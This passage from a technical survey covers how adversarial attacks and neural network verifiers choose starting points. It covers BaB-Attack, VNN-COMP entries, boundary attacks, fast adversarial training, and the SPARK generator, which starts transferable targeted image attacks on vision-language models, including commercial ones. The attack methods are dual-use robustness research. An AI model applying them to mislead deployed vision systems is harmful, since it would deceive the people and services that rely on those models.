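OVAL is a branch-and-bound verifier that tests its candidates directly and also uses some of them to start a gradient attack. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, describe the version they used to evaluate their trained networks. Before any splitting, they ran a 40-step PGD attack and tried to certify the image with two fast bounding methods. If neither settled the question, branch and bound ran for up to 1,800 seconds per image, with two further searches for counterexamples:

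- For every sub-problem, OVAL evaluates the network at the point where the lower bound on the margin reaches its minimum.
- Some of these points, together with random points from the ball, become starting points for a 500-step attack called MI-FGSM, which adds momentum from earlier gradients to each step. OVAL repeats this attack with randomly drawn step sizes, decay rates and momentum, and stops early if success looks unlikely.

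The points from the bounds take almost no extra computation, so under the break-even rule for informed starts, even a small increase in the success rate would justify using them. Adding random points is sensible because neighbouring sub-problems may produce almost the same corner. OVAL computes the bounds on hidden units only once, before the first split, which probably makes the corners more alike.

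De Palma and colleagues counted an image as empirically robust only if all these searches failed, so their measured robust accuracy already reflects starting points from a verifier. Their description of the procedure does not break down the successes by type of start, so how much the bounds contributed is unknown. An earlier description of OVAL, in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022), mentions repeated MI-FGSM attacks with varied settings but no starting points from the bounds.

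VeriNet, the verifier presented in Henriksen and Lomuscio's *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, gets its starting points from linear programming. It passes the linear bounds from symbolic interval propagation to a solver, which checks whether any input in the region could satisfy the conditions for a counterexample. If none could, the region is safe. Otherwise the solver returns a possible counterexample, which may be spurious because the bounds are loose. VeriNet then runs gradient descent from that point to look for a real one nearby.

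The solver's point need not be a corner of the ball, because other constraints can exclude the corners. It also need not be the point with the lowest bound, since the solver only has to find a point that satisfies the constraints.

Henriksen and Lomuscio report that VeriNet was about a thousand times faster than earlier complete verifiers on MNIST cases with counterexamples, and about ten times faster on safe cases. It found every counterexample in under a second, while comparable verifiers timed out after an hour on several of the same cases. The much larger speedup on cases with counterexamples suggests that most of it came from the gradient search. But the comparison was only with other verifiers, and ordinary PGD from random starts might have found many of these counterexamples just as quickly.

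### How BaB-Attack searches ReLU states

In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) turned a verifier into an attack called BaB-Attack. It searches over the on/off states of a network's ReLUs instead of over its inputs.

Every input puts each ReLU in one of two states, so a network with N ReLUs has at most 2ᴺ patterns. Fixing a pattern makes the network linear. The search is therefore a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input z between l and u and output ẑ, the constraints are

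ẑ ≥ 0, ẑ ≥ z, ẑ ≤ u·s, ẑ ≤ z − l·(1 − s), with s = 0 or 1

Setting s to 0 forces the output to be zero, and setting s to 1 forces it to equal z. If s can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints also allow outputs that the real unit cannot produce, up to the same upper line as in the previous section.

A general-purpose solver can work on this program directly but can take hours even on a small network. BaB-Attack instead directs the solver's search with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that computes bounds for thousands of sub-problems in parallel on a GPU.

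A verifier usually splits the sub-problem with the worst bound first. It has to settle all of them, so its search tree becomes wide and shallow. An attack needs only one counterexample and benefits from going deep quickly. BaB-Attack fixes eight ReLUs at a time, which creates 256 sub-problems from each one that it has kept. It discards those that the bounds certify and samples from the rest with

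probability of keeping a sub-problem ∝ exp(−0.1 × lower bound on its margin)

A sub-problem with a bound of −10 is about 2.2 times as likely to be picked first as one with a bound of −2, so the search, called beam search, favours sub-problems with more negative bounds without ignoring the others. After fixing only some of the ReLUs, BaB-Attack passes the most promising sub-problems to Gurobi, a commercial solver, which then has far fewer ReLU states left to decide.

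Cheap attacks guide the search too. BaB-Attack keeps a pool of images that the network still classifies correctly, but only by a small margin. PGD with ODI starts supplies the first of them. More come from the solver and from α,β-CROWN, which runs PGD on points derived from its own bounds. The pool keeps the candidates with the smallest margins and distinct ReLU patterns, and BaB-Attack uses it in two ways:

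- **Diving.** If the candidates agree on the state of a ReLU, BaB-Attack fixes that state in the sub-problems from the beam search. This skips many levels of the tree.
- **Large neighbourhood search.** BaB-Attack takes the ReLU pattern of one candidate, frees the ReLUs on which the pool disagrees, and asks the solver for the best setting of those.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues fixed a ReLU during diving only if it had the same state in every candidate. For the neighbourhood search, they set the disagreement threshold to zero. Taken literally, their formula would then free every ReLU, so they presumably meant to free only those whose state differed between candidates. If so, both methods fix the same ReLUs to the same states for a given pool, but diving also imposes the states chosen by the beam search, while the neighbourhood search leaves all the other ReLUs to the solver.

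Zhang and colleagues also tried restarting PGD from the candidates in the pool, but this did not help. PGD or a stronger attack had already optimised these candidates, so they were probably close to local minima of the margin. A small margin alone does not make a point a good start for another attack of the same kind. The solver can do better because it can switch many ReLUs at once and reach a different part of the ball without following the gradient.

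### Results on undecided images

Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on images on which three less compute-intensive attacks had failed: PGD towards each wrong class with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, the same attack with ODI starts, and AutoAttack. They removed the images that α,β-CROWN could certify and called the rest "hard instances". In the slides for the paper, they describe these as images that no verifier can certify, but in the published experiment they used only α,β-CROWN to filter them.

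The table compares BaB-Attack with Gurobi solving the full integer program. Networks A and B classify MNIST digits (ε = 0.3), and C to F classify CIFAR-10 images (ε = 2/255). The average times exclude images on which the method timed out.

| Network | Hard instances | Broken by Gurobi | Broken by BaB-Attack | Gurobi, average seconds | BaB-Attack, average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | 20 | 20 | 66 | 36 |
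| B | 616 | 20 | 32 | 2,210 | 167 |
| C | 151 | 3 | 3 | 989 | 55 |
| D | 265 | 1 | 1 | 867 | 96 |
| E | 914 | 3 | 6 | 1,852 | 108 |
| F | 1,207 | 9 | 26 | 938 | 66 |

BaB-Attack broke 88 images and Gurobi broke 56. On networks B to F, BaB-Attack was 9 to 18 times as fast on average, although the two averages can cover different images. Both methods had eight CPU cores and a limit of one hour per image, and Gurobi started from tight bounds on the hidden units. BaB-Attack also used a GPU throughout its search, so the hardware was not equal.

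These 88 images are real failures for gradient attacks, even with very many restarts. By the rule for repeated failures, if 500 runs on an image all fail, the success rate of a single run is below about 0.6% at 95% confidence. Breaking such images with more random starts would therefore take a lot of compute, if it worked at all.

However, the 88 images are under 3% of the 3,200 hard instances, and the rest remained undecided. Measured robust accuracy also fell only slightly, from 73.62% to 73.30% on network B, the largest drop, and from 21.07% to 20.81% on network F. On network F, α,β-CROWN had certified only 9% of the test images, so BaB-Attack closed little of the gap between certified and measured accuracy.

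Six other attacks did much worse than BaB-Attack on the same images. Square Attack broke seven, the "plus" version of AutoAttack and the distributionally adversarial attack broke two each, and FAB broke none. This comparison favours BaB-Attack, because Zhang and colleagues had selected the images by removing those that PGD and AutoAttack could break. Square Attack took about 8 to 12 seconds per image, and the others took less than 4.

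Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of BaB-Attack to see which ones mattered. For network A, they report this test on 20 images.

| Version | Broken on A (of 20) | Broken on B (of 616) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with random choices | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by the verifier | 16 | 6 |
| Guided beam search and diving | 16 | 10 |
| Guided beam search and neighbourhood search | 20 | 31 |
| All parts | 20 | 32 |

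The verifier's bounds doubled the number of successes on network A but added only two on network B. Most of the gain on network B came from the neighbourhood search, which relies on the integer solver and on near misses from attacks that need little compute. The beam search may have fixed some ReLUs in states that ruled out the counterexamples, which would explain why diving helped much less with the same pool.

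BaB-Attack works only on networks small enough for a verifier to handle. It also takes minutes per image, so Zhang and colleagues recommend it only for images that faster attacks leave undecided. There may be few images left to try it on. When they examined two more CIFAR-10 networks, both trained with a certified defence, only one image across both was still undecided after the faster attacks and α,β-CROWN.

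### Attack results in exact solvers

BaB-Attack passes information in both directions, since the results of attacks that need little computation also help the solver. Giving a solver a known solution at the beginning is called a warm start. How much this helps depends on the problem.

Suppose PGD has found an image with a margin of 0.05, just short of a misclassification. A solver that minimizes the margin can then discard every sub-problem whose lower bound exceeds 0.05. A verifier only has to determine whether the margin can reach zero, so it already discards every sub-problem whose lower bound is above zero, and the image doesn't let it discard any more. The image can still help by indicating which ReLU states to try first, which is how BaB-Attack uses its pool.

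An attack can save more work when the solver is looking for the smallest radius at which a counterexample exists. If the attack finds a counterexample at a distance of 0.1, the solver never has to consider a larger ball. Bounds are tighter over a smaller ball, and more ReLUs keep the same state throughout it, so the remaining integer program is easier to solve.

*Improving Neural Network Verification Efficiency Through Perturbation Refinement* (Patil and Främling, 2023) uses attacks that need little computation to get a rough first estimate of the bounds, then tightens them with symbolic interval propagation. It uses Gurobi for the integer program and reports state-of-the-art verification accuracy on MNIST with much less computation.

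Such a method must keep the attack's estimates separate from the proof. An attack can show that a hidden unit reaches a certain value, but not that it never exceeds that value. If the inputs to a unit observed during an attack range from −0.8 to 2.5 but the true range is −1 to 3, a solver that used the observed limits could exclude a real counterexample. The limits in the final program must therefore come from sound bounds.

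### Which verifiers attack first

Many verifiers look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof, because finding one makes the proof unnecessary. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) begins with a gradient search and uses a learned policy to decide how to combine this search with proof attempts. *PEREGRiNN* (2020) instead draws points uniformly from the input region and runs the network on each, with no gradient steps. By the same reasoning as for repeated restarts, uniform sampling works well only if counterexamples fill a noticeable share of the region.

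The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, publishes descriptions written by the teams. In 2025, a proof or a valid counterexample earned ten points, and a wrong answer lost 150. There was no longer a bonus for speed, so a quick attack helped a team only if the verifier would otherwise have run out of time. The table summarises what the seven teams wrote about searching for counterexamples, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

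| Place | Tool | Search for counterexamples in the team's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | no initial attack |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | no initial attack |
| 3 | PyRAT | no initial attack |
| 4 | CORA | no initial attack, but repeatedly encloses the set of unsafe inputs |
| 5 | NNV | tests a fixed number of sampled inputs before any proof |
| 6 | nnenum | no initial attack |
| 7 | SobolBox | tests evenly spread samples and refines the most extreme ones with a gradient-based optimiser |

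NNV is the only verifier in the table whose team describes a search for counterexamples followed by a proof. SobolBox also searches first, but no sound proof follows. If it finds no counterexample, it can report that the property holds, an answer its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound".

The descriptions are short and may leave out attacks that the other tools run. The 2025 description of α,β-CROWN mentions no attack, but Zhang and colleagues report that it runs PGD from points derived from its bounds, and that they have added BaB-Attack to it. Similarly, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) lists VeriNet's gradient search as one of several optimisations.

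The choice of test problems also affects how much an initial attack can achieve. For a benchmark of vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that PGD could break with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, along with images that a basic verifier could certify easily. Another run of PGD from random starts would find few counterexamples on the remaining images, so a verifier needs better starting points or a different search to find them.

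*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new entrant, ACT, whose developers listed several counterexample search methods among the influences on its branch and bound. ACT finished tenth of 13 tools, and α,β-CROWN won again.

In 2026 the organisers also required counterexamples to satisfy the input limits exactly, whereas earlier competitions had allowed a small tolerance. This matters for corner points because every coordinate of a corner is on a limit, so a rounding error can push the point just outside the ball and make it invalid. A verifier can avoid this by moving the point slightly inwards and running the network on it again, as long as the point is still misclassified.

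## Starting from known or generated adversarial inputs

Some attacks start outside the perturbation ball, where it is easy to find an input that the network classifies differently from the original. If the original is a photograph of a cat, the attack can start from any photograph of a dog and move towards the cat until it enters the ball, staying in the region where the network's output is not "cat". Other attacks start inside the ball, from a perturbation that a trained generator produces.

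### Following the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin h is zero. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced an attack that moves along this boundary by trial and error, using only the network's answers. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, replaced the trial and error with gradients. Their attack first needs a point on the wrong side of the boundary, and they list three sources for it:

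- random noise
- a real image that the network puts in another class
- the output of another attack

The experiments always used the real image nearest to the original in straight-line distance. A binary search along the line between the two images then finds a point where the network's answer changes. It takes at most 10 halvings to locate that point to within about a thousandth of the distance between the images. If the answer changes several times along the line, the search finds one of the changes, not necessarily the nearest.

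From there, each step solves a small optimisation problem. Let x̃ be the current point and b the gradient of the margin there. The attack chooses the step δ that

minimises ‖x̃ + δ − x‖ subject to h(x̃) + b·δ = 0 and ‖δ‖₂² ≤ r

It also keeps every pixel within its permitted range. The first condition places the new point on the boundary as far as the linear approximation holds, and r keeps the step short enough for the approximation to be reasonable. (The paper prints this condition as b·δ = h(x̃), without the minus sign that the approximation requires.)

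A two-pixel example shows the effect. Suppose the original image is (0, 0) and the margin is 1 − 2x₁ − x₂. An attack that reaches the boundary at (0, 1) has changed the second pixel by 1. Moving along the boundary from there lowers the second pixel by 2 for every increase of 1 in the first, and the larger of the two pixel changes is smallest at (1/3, 1/3). The attack reaches that point in three steps of at most 0.25 each. An L∞ ball of radius 0.4 around the original image contains the end point but not the starting point.

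Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are most reliable near the decision boundary, where the network is undecided between two classes. PGD usually starts at a random point near the original image, where the cross-entropy gradient of a very confident network can be almost zero. Their boundary attack avoids this problem by staying at the boundary and using the margin between the two classes instead of the cross-entropy.

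They tested six networks on 1,000 images each, choosing radii at which the best attack would leave about 50% accuracy. They ran each attack five times with each of its settings and kept the best result for each image. The table shows accuracy under untargeted attack. Adam is an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel.

| Network | Radius | PGD | PGD with Adam | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
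| MadryLab, MNIST | 0.33 | 60.1% | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Kolter and Wong, MNIST | 0.15 | 76.5% | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| Distillation, MNIST | 0.1 | 32.1% | 31.3% | 31.2% |
| MadryLab, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| Logit pairing, small ImageNet images | 0.0015 | 53.3% | 53.5% | 42.5% |
| Undefended ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.0006 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 37.0% |

The boundary attack was the strongest on all six networks, but its starting point does not explain all of its advantage. On the first network, changing PGD's optimiser closed more than half of the gap. The largest gap is on the undefended network, at a radius of about 0.15 grey levels out of 255. The loss should be close to linear in such a small ball, so the starting point should hardly matter. PGD used cross-entropy there, whose gradient is spread over many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the boundary attack's margin loss may explain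 much of the difference.

### How much the first point matters

Brendel and colleagues did not compare their three sources of starting points. Their closest test varied the number of settings and repetitions. Using one setting instead of eight weakened the attack by 4%. Using one setting and one repetition, instead of eight and five, weakened it by 15 to 19%, and weakened PGD by about as much. Repeating the attack therefore helped more than tuning it. But the nearest real image is the same in every repetition, so the test does not measure the effect of starting from a different image.

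The nearest image is not always the best starting point. In the one-dimensional example, L(x) = 0.4·relu(−x) + 2·relu(x − 0.3), the loss passes the violation threshold of 0.5 at x = 0.55, inside the ball of radius 1, and at x = −1.25, outside it. Suppose the known violations are at −1.5 and 2. A binary search towards the original input from −1.5, the nearer one, stops at −1.25, while a search from 2 stops at 0.55. In one dimension the boundary consists of separate points, so the attack cannot move along it from −1.25 to 0.55. In an image classifier the boundary is a surface, and the attack can often move a long way along it, but it can still stop at a point that is only locally the closest to the original input.

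Research on attacks that use only the network's answers suggests that the choice of starting point can matter a great deal. These attacks often start from an arbitrary image of the target class, and *Copy and Paste* (2019) notes that they then need many steps to get close to the original. *CGBA* (2023) tried a few candidates instead of a single random image, kept the one whose direction gave the closest boundary point, and reported a significant improvement. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks of this type still start from random noise, a random image or the same change to every pixel. They instead built a starting point from the image's frequency statistics, and report that it lies closer to the boundary than random ones. A gradient attack computes the slope of the boundary at every step, so it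 can probably recover from a poor start more easily.

In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) tested the boundary attack starting from randomly chosen images of other classes, with several restarts. Their own attack normally starts from the original image. It takes gradient steps inside a ball, shrinking the ball after each success and enlarging it after each failure. In almost all their tests, the changes it found were on average no larger than those found by the other attacks. An attack therefore doesn't have to start on the wrong side of the boundary to find small changes.

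Their attack can also start from a misclassified image, which they say can greatly speed up convergence. It then looks for the smallest ball around the clean image whose closest point to that start is still misclassified. If the ball is a box, this means clipping each pixel separately instead of moving along a straight line. Suppose one pixel of the start differs from the clean image by 0.9 and the others by 0.3. Moving in a straight line from the clean image to the edge of a box of radius 0.3 changes the other pixels by only 0.1. Clipping changes them by 0.3, so it keeps more of the misclassified image.

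### Starting points for a search over linear regions

Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, also begin on the boundary but search from there without descending a loss. Their attack uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear within any region where its units keep the same on/off states. Finding the smallest change within a region that alters the predicted class is therefore a convex problem, which a solver can handle reliably. Solving it in every region would give the true minimum, but there are far too many regions, so the attack needs a promising starting point.

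An earlier version used the output of DeepFool, a fast gradient attack. Croce and colleagues preferred not to depend on another attack and chose the starts as follows:

1. Rank the wrong classes by the network's output at the original image and keep the top M.
2. For each of these classes, find the nearest training image that the network correctly puts in it.
3. Search the line from the original to that image for the closest point with a different predicted class.

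On MNIST, the attack uses M = 5, which gives five starts that usually lead towards different classes, whereas random restarts tend to lead towards the same wrong class. From each start, the attack samples points near the best solution so far, with a bias towards the original image, and solves the convex problem in each new region. It stops after 500 regions.

Croce and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that MadryLab had trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, but they limited the Euclidean distance instead. At a radius of 2, accuracy on 500 images was 81.2% after one PGD run, 53.6% after 10,000 runs and 3.2% after the region search. At least 252 images therefore withstood 10,000 random starts even though an adversarial example existed within the radius. By the rule for repeated failures, the success rate per run is probably below 0.03% for most of these images.

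The two methods did not get equal computing time. PGD used 400,000 gradients per image. The region search solves up to 2,500 problems per image, and if it solves all of them for the full 500 iterations each, it needs at least 1.25 million passes through the network. The region search was also not always the stronger attack. On a network trained against Euclidean attacks, 10,000 PGD runs reduced accuracy to 36.6% at a radius of 2.5, while the region search reduced it to 41.6%.

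The boundary attack supports the result on the MadryLab network. Brendel and colleagues found a median Euclidean change of 1.15 there, against 3.24 for the Carlini and Wagner attack. Under the region search, the network's accuracy falls from 73.6% at a radius of 1 to 25.8% at 1.5, so the median change for that attack also lies between 1 and 1.5. The boundary attack and the region search share little except their kind of starting point, which makes it more likely that the start contributed. However, neither group ran its search from random points in the ball as a control.

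### Mixing an input with the opposite class

An attacker can also start part of the way towards a misclassified example without looking for the boundary at all. In 2025, the machine-learning conference ECML-PKDD hosted a challenge called Colliding with Adversaries. Stefanopoulos and Voskou (2025), in *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution*, describe the winning entry for its attack task. The data were 5,000 simulated particle collisions, each with 87 features, and the network sorted them into two kinds without a single error. Entrants had to flip as many answers as possible with the smallest changes:

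score = share of answers flipped × e^(−20D)

Here D is the average sum of the absolute changes to an input's features, taken over the successful attacks.

Each run used plain gradient descent with two objectives. While the network was still right, the run increased the cross-entropy, and once the answer had flipped, it reduced the size of the change. Stefanopoulos and Voskou made 150 rounds of 20 parallel runs, with these starting points:

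| Runs | Starting point |
|---|---|
| 1 | the original input |
| 2 | the best adversarial input so far |
| 3–10 | random mixtures of those two |
| 11–20 | random mixtures of the original and an example with the opposite label |

A mixture is a random point on the line between two inputs. In the last ten runs, the mixture could fall on either side of the boundary, but the far end of the line was a known example with the opposite answer. Between rounds, each run either took a new start or continued from where it was, with equal probability.

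A plain attack of 50,000 steps scored 0.934, just below the second-placed entry. One round of the full method scored 0.956, and all 150 rounds scored 0.9756. Counting the short follow-up runs, one round takes 55,000 steps per input, only 10% more than the plain attack, while 150 rounds take about 165 times as many. All the answers had flipped within a few rounds, so the rest of the improvement came from smaller changes, with D falling from about 0.002 to 0.0012.

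Stefanopoulos and Voskou say that mixing with the opposite class was effective on the inputs hardest to flip, where the local gradient was a poor guide. The scores don't isolate this effect, because a round also uses other starts and randomly chosen step sizes. With only two classes, the attacker never has to choose which wrong class to move towards.

### SPARK: a generator that proposes the start

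The third source that Brendel and colleagues listed, the output of another attack, normally requires running that attack on every image. A trained network can produce a similar output in a few forward passes. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) used a generator to start attacks during training, and *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reused stored perturbations. In *Beyond Random Starts*, a preprint from November, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a generator called SPARK to start attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words.

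These attacks take a source image and a target image, and change the source slightly so that a model describes it as the target. The attacker cannot see inside that model, so the attack uses gradients from several public image encoders, which turn images into lists of numbers, to make the altered source's numbers resemble the target's in every encoder. The attacker hopes the effect carries over to the unseen model. Such attacks usually start from random noise and take hundreds of steps. The main experiments limit the perturbation to a ball of radius 16/255.

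SPARK starts from uniform noise too, but refines it four times with the same small network G:

sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + G(source, target features, δₖ/ε, k)
δₖ₊₁ = ε · tanh(sₖ₊₁)

The perturbation after step k is δₖ, and sₖ is the same perturbation on an unbounded scale. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no pixel can change by more than ε, so no projection is needed. The target features are the encoders' outputs for the target image.

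Shahgir and colleagues trained the generator on 50,400 pairs of ImageNet images. They assigned each of 800 classes a fixed target class and used 63 pairs for each assignment. They took the training loss from PRAFAttack, a recent gradient attack, and averaged it over all four refinements so that each would produce a usable perturbation. The generator needs gradients through the encoders only during training. To start an existing attack, they replaced its random noise with SPARK's final perturbation and changed nothing else.

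Reusing one network for all four refinements worked better than using separate weights for each. Without any later gradient steps, the shared network succeeded on 53.4% of pairs, compared with 50.8% for the version with separate weights, even though the latter had lower training and validation losses. A lower loss on the known encoders evidently does not guarantee more success on unseen models.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar images

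The table gives the average success rate over six open models after 300 gradient steps. Each test set has 1,000 pairs. The unseen classes are 200 ImageNet classes that Shahgir and colleagues left out of training, and ObjectNet is a separate collection of photographs.

| Attack | Start | Familiar classes | Unseen classes | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAFAttack | random | 61.6% | 58.8% | 43.0% |
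| PRAFAttack | SPARK | 69.0% | 66.6% | 52.0% |
| MPCAttack | random | 48.5% | 44.7% | 31.6% |
| MPCAttack | SPARK | 59.9% | 57.8% | 40.9% |
| MAttack-V2 | random | 50.5% | 49.7% | 30.7% |
| MAttack-V2 | SPARK | 65.8% | 64.5% | 45.4% |

On familiar classes, the gains are 7.4, 11.4 and 15.3 percentage points. PRAFAttack is the fairest test of the starting point because SPARK was trained on the same loss. For the other two attacks, the gains also reflect the stronger objective SPARK was trained on. SPARK alone, with no gradient steps, beats both of them on familiar classes. When trained on MPCAttack's type of loss, SPARK alone reached only 41.6%.

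The gains barely change on unseen classes, at 7.8, 13.1 and 14.8 points, so the generator did not merely memorise which target belongs to which class. The success rate of its own perturbations falls much more, from 53.4% on familiar classes to 40.8% on unseen ones and 19.9% on ObjectNet. On ObjectNet, SPARK alone does far worse than PRAFAttack but still raises PRAFAttack's success by 9 points, so a start can be useful without being a successful attack. Conversely, near misses from earlier attacks in BaB-Attack's candidate pool made poor starts for PGD.

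Without retraining, the generator also improved a stronger version of PRAFAttack that uses five encoders instead of three. On familiar classes, it raised the average success rate against GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon from 48.8% to 53.2%.

All these figures depend on how Shahgir and colleagues judged success. The attacked model described the target image and the altered image in one sentence each. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, then rated the similarity of the two sentences from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as a success. Under the judge's instructions, 0.5 can mean the same subject with missing details. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Terra, rated the pairs 0.116 higher on average. Under this more lenient judge, the five-encoder attack's gain on the six open models persisted but shrank, from 3.7 to 2.9 points on familiar classes and from 5.9 to 4.4 on ObjectNet.

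### A faster search or a better end point?

With a SPARK start, PRAFAttack reached 63.4% after only 50 steps, compared with 61.6% after 300 steps from random noise, so the SPARK start clearly makes the attack faster. Whether it also improves the final result depends on how both versions perform in longer runs.

After 600 steps on familiar classes, PRAFAttack succeeded on 70.2% of pairs from SPARK starts and 66.8% from random ones. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that SPARK provides more than an initial acceleration. But the gap had shrunk from 7.4 points to 3.4. Pooling the three test sets gives the same picture:

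| Steps | Random start | SPARK start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 54.4% | 62.5% | 8.1 points |
| 600 | 61.0% | 64.1% | 3.1 points |

The second 300 steps added about 6.5 points to the random runs and 1.5 to the others. At 600 steps the gap was still positive on all six models, but it was not statistically significant on InternVL3.5 and Phi-4 after correction for the number of tests. The gap also narrowed in a smaller ball of radius 8/255, from 2.9 to 1.7 points on familiar classes.

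The random runs had not converged at 600 steps, and Shahgir and colleagues note that PRAFAttack continues to improve after 1,000. If the pooled gap shrank by the same proportion with each doubling of the step count, it would be a little over 1 point at 1,200 steps. The published figures therefore show that the advantage lasts beyond the first few hundred steps, but not that it persists at convergence. This makes no practical difference to a user who will stop at 300 steps.

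### What the generator costs

Producing one start takes about 0.37 trillion arithmetic operations, compared with 57 trillion for a 300-step PRAFAttack run with three encoders. This adds less than 1% to the computation, so under the break-even rule for informed starts, a tiny gain in success is enough to justify it. Training took far more computation, at 13.1 million trillion operations, equivalent to about 230,000 of those runs or 14,700 runs with five encoders.

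Shahgir and colleagues calculate that the attack must run on about 22,000 images to save as much computation as training uses. This figure is for the five-encoder attack, where 100 steps from a SPARK start do about as well as 300 from a random one. With three encoders, each step takes much less computation, so cutting steps saves less. Going from 300 steps to 50 saves about 47 trillion operations per image, and it takes about 278,000 images to offset the training. A robustness test on a few thousand images would save less computation than training uses, but anyone who uses the published weights can skip the training.

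The generator needs to be trained again for a new perturbation radius. When Shahgir and colleagues rescaled or clipped perturbations from the 16/255 generator to fit half that radius, at most 5.3% succeeded without further gradient steps. A generator trained for the smaller radius reached 22.1%.

Informed starts can also make an attack slower and weaker. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) reports such a case from research on making networks forget training data. Attacks that started from the clean image succeeded almost every time, while those that started from a point derived from the influence of training examples succeeded 56.9% of the time, no more often than attacks from an FGSM start. The influence-based attacks also took 29.5 to 35.5% longer in total than the faster of the other two.

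A simpler start may sometimes work as well as a generator. In *PrivMark* (2026), which alters images to stop vision-language models from revealing private information, replacing the generator's start with a zero start reduced performance by 4 to 8 percentage points. But 93.6% of the energy in the generator's perturbations lay along a single direction common to all images. According to *PrivMark*, adding that one perturbation to every image would probably recover most of the gain, although this has not been tested directly. A single perturbation is unlikely to work for all 800 of SPARK's target classes, but one stored perturbation per class might. Shahgir and colleagues compared SPARK's starts with random noise, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires a generator.

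## Starting points and regions used during training

In adversarial training, a network learns from attacked images. Before each update, the training algorithm attacks a batch of images, and it then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered versions. The ideal is to minimise the worst-case loss:

minimise over θ the average of max { L(x′; θ) : x′ in the ball around x }

The algorithm can't compute this maximum, so it uses the loss at the attack's final point, which is only a lower bound. A weak attack in evaluation only makes the measured robust accuracy too high, but in training it also affects what the network learns. The network doesn't learn to correct the counterexamples the attack misses, and an update can lower the training loss by making the attack fail while the counterexamples remain.

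### Single-step training and its collapse

Training with ten-step PGD takes 11 gradient computations per batch, ten for the attack and one for the weights, while training with FGSM takes two. But when FGSM starts from the clean image, training often ends in catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to PGD suddenly disappears while robustness to FGSM stays high.

De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, reproduced the collapse on CIFAR-10 by training a PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, for 30 epochs (passes through the training set). With ε = 8/255, accuracy under multi-step attacks dropped to nearly zero about halfway through training. Accuracy under FGSM on the training images jumped at the same moment, so monitoring FGSM alone would have hidden the collapse. With ε = 24/255, the network had lost its robustness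 to multi-step attacks by the third epoch.

This can happen when the loss is relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5), the curve used earlier for interval gradients. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and returns to 0 at x = 1. If the original input is 0.1 and the radius is 0.9, the ball runs from −0.8 to 1. The slope at 0.1 is positive, so FGSM jumps to x = 1, where the loss is 0. The loss at the original input was higher, at 0.1, so training has nothing to correct. PGD with small steps climbs to the peak. A single step half as long as FGSM's would also land near the peak, at x = 0.55, where the loss is 0.45.

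### What the random start changes

Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed a remedy in 2020. Their attack starts at a uniformly random point in the ball, takes one step of 1.25ε along the sign of the gradient, and clips the result to the ball. According to De Palma and colleagues, this prevents the collapse at moderate values of ε.

It doesn't always do so. *Initializing Perturbations in Multiple Directions for Fast Adversarial Training* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2020) reports that such networks are still quite likely to overfit and lose their resistance to PGD. In the example above, random-start FGSM never finds the peak. It doesn't move if it starts to the left of 0, goes to 1 if it starts between 0 and 0.5, and jumps back past 0 if it starts beyond 0.5. The loss is 0 at every end point. If real networks behave similarly, the random start has to stop such peaks from forming, because random-start FGSM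 can't reliably find them afterwards.

In 2022, De Jorge and colleagues proposed N-FGSM. They usually drew the noise from a ball of twice the radius, took a step of ε, and did not clip the result to the original ball. Many of the training images therefore lie outside the ball in which the network is supposed to be robust. The table compares the variants, assuming that the noise in a coordinate is independent of the gradient's sign and ignoring the limits on pixel values. The typical change is the square root of the average squared change in a coordinate.

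| Attack | Noise | Step | Clipped to the ball | Typical change | Coordinates strictly inside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | ε | no need | 1.00ε | 0% |
| Random-start FGSM | up to ε | 1.25ε | yes | 0.89ε | 37.5% |
| Random-start FGSM, long step | up to ε | 2ε or more | yes | 1.00ε | 0% |
| N-FGSM | up to 2ε | ε | no | 1.53ε | 50% |

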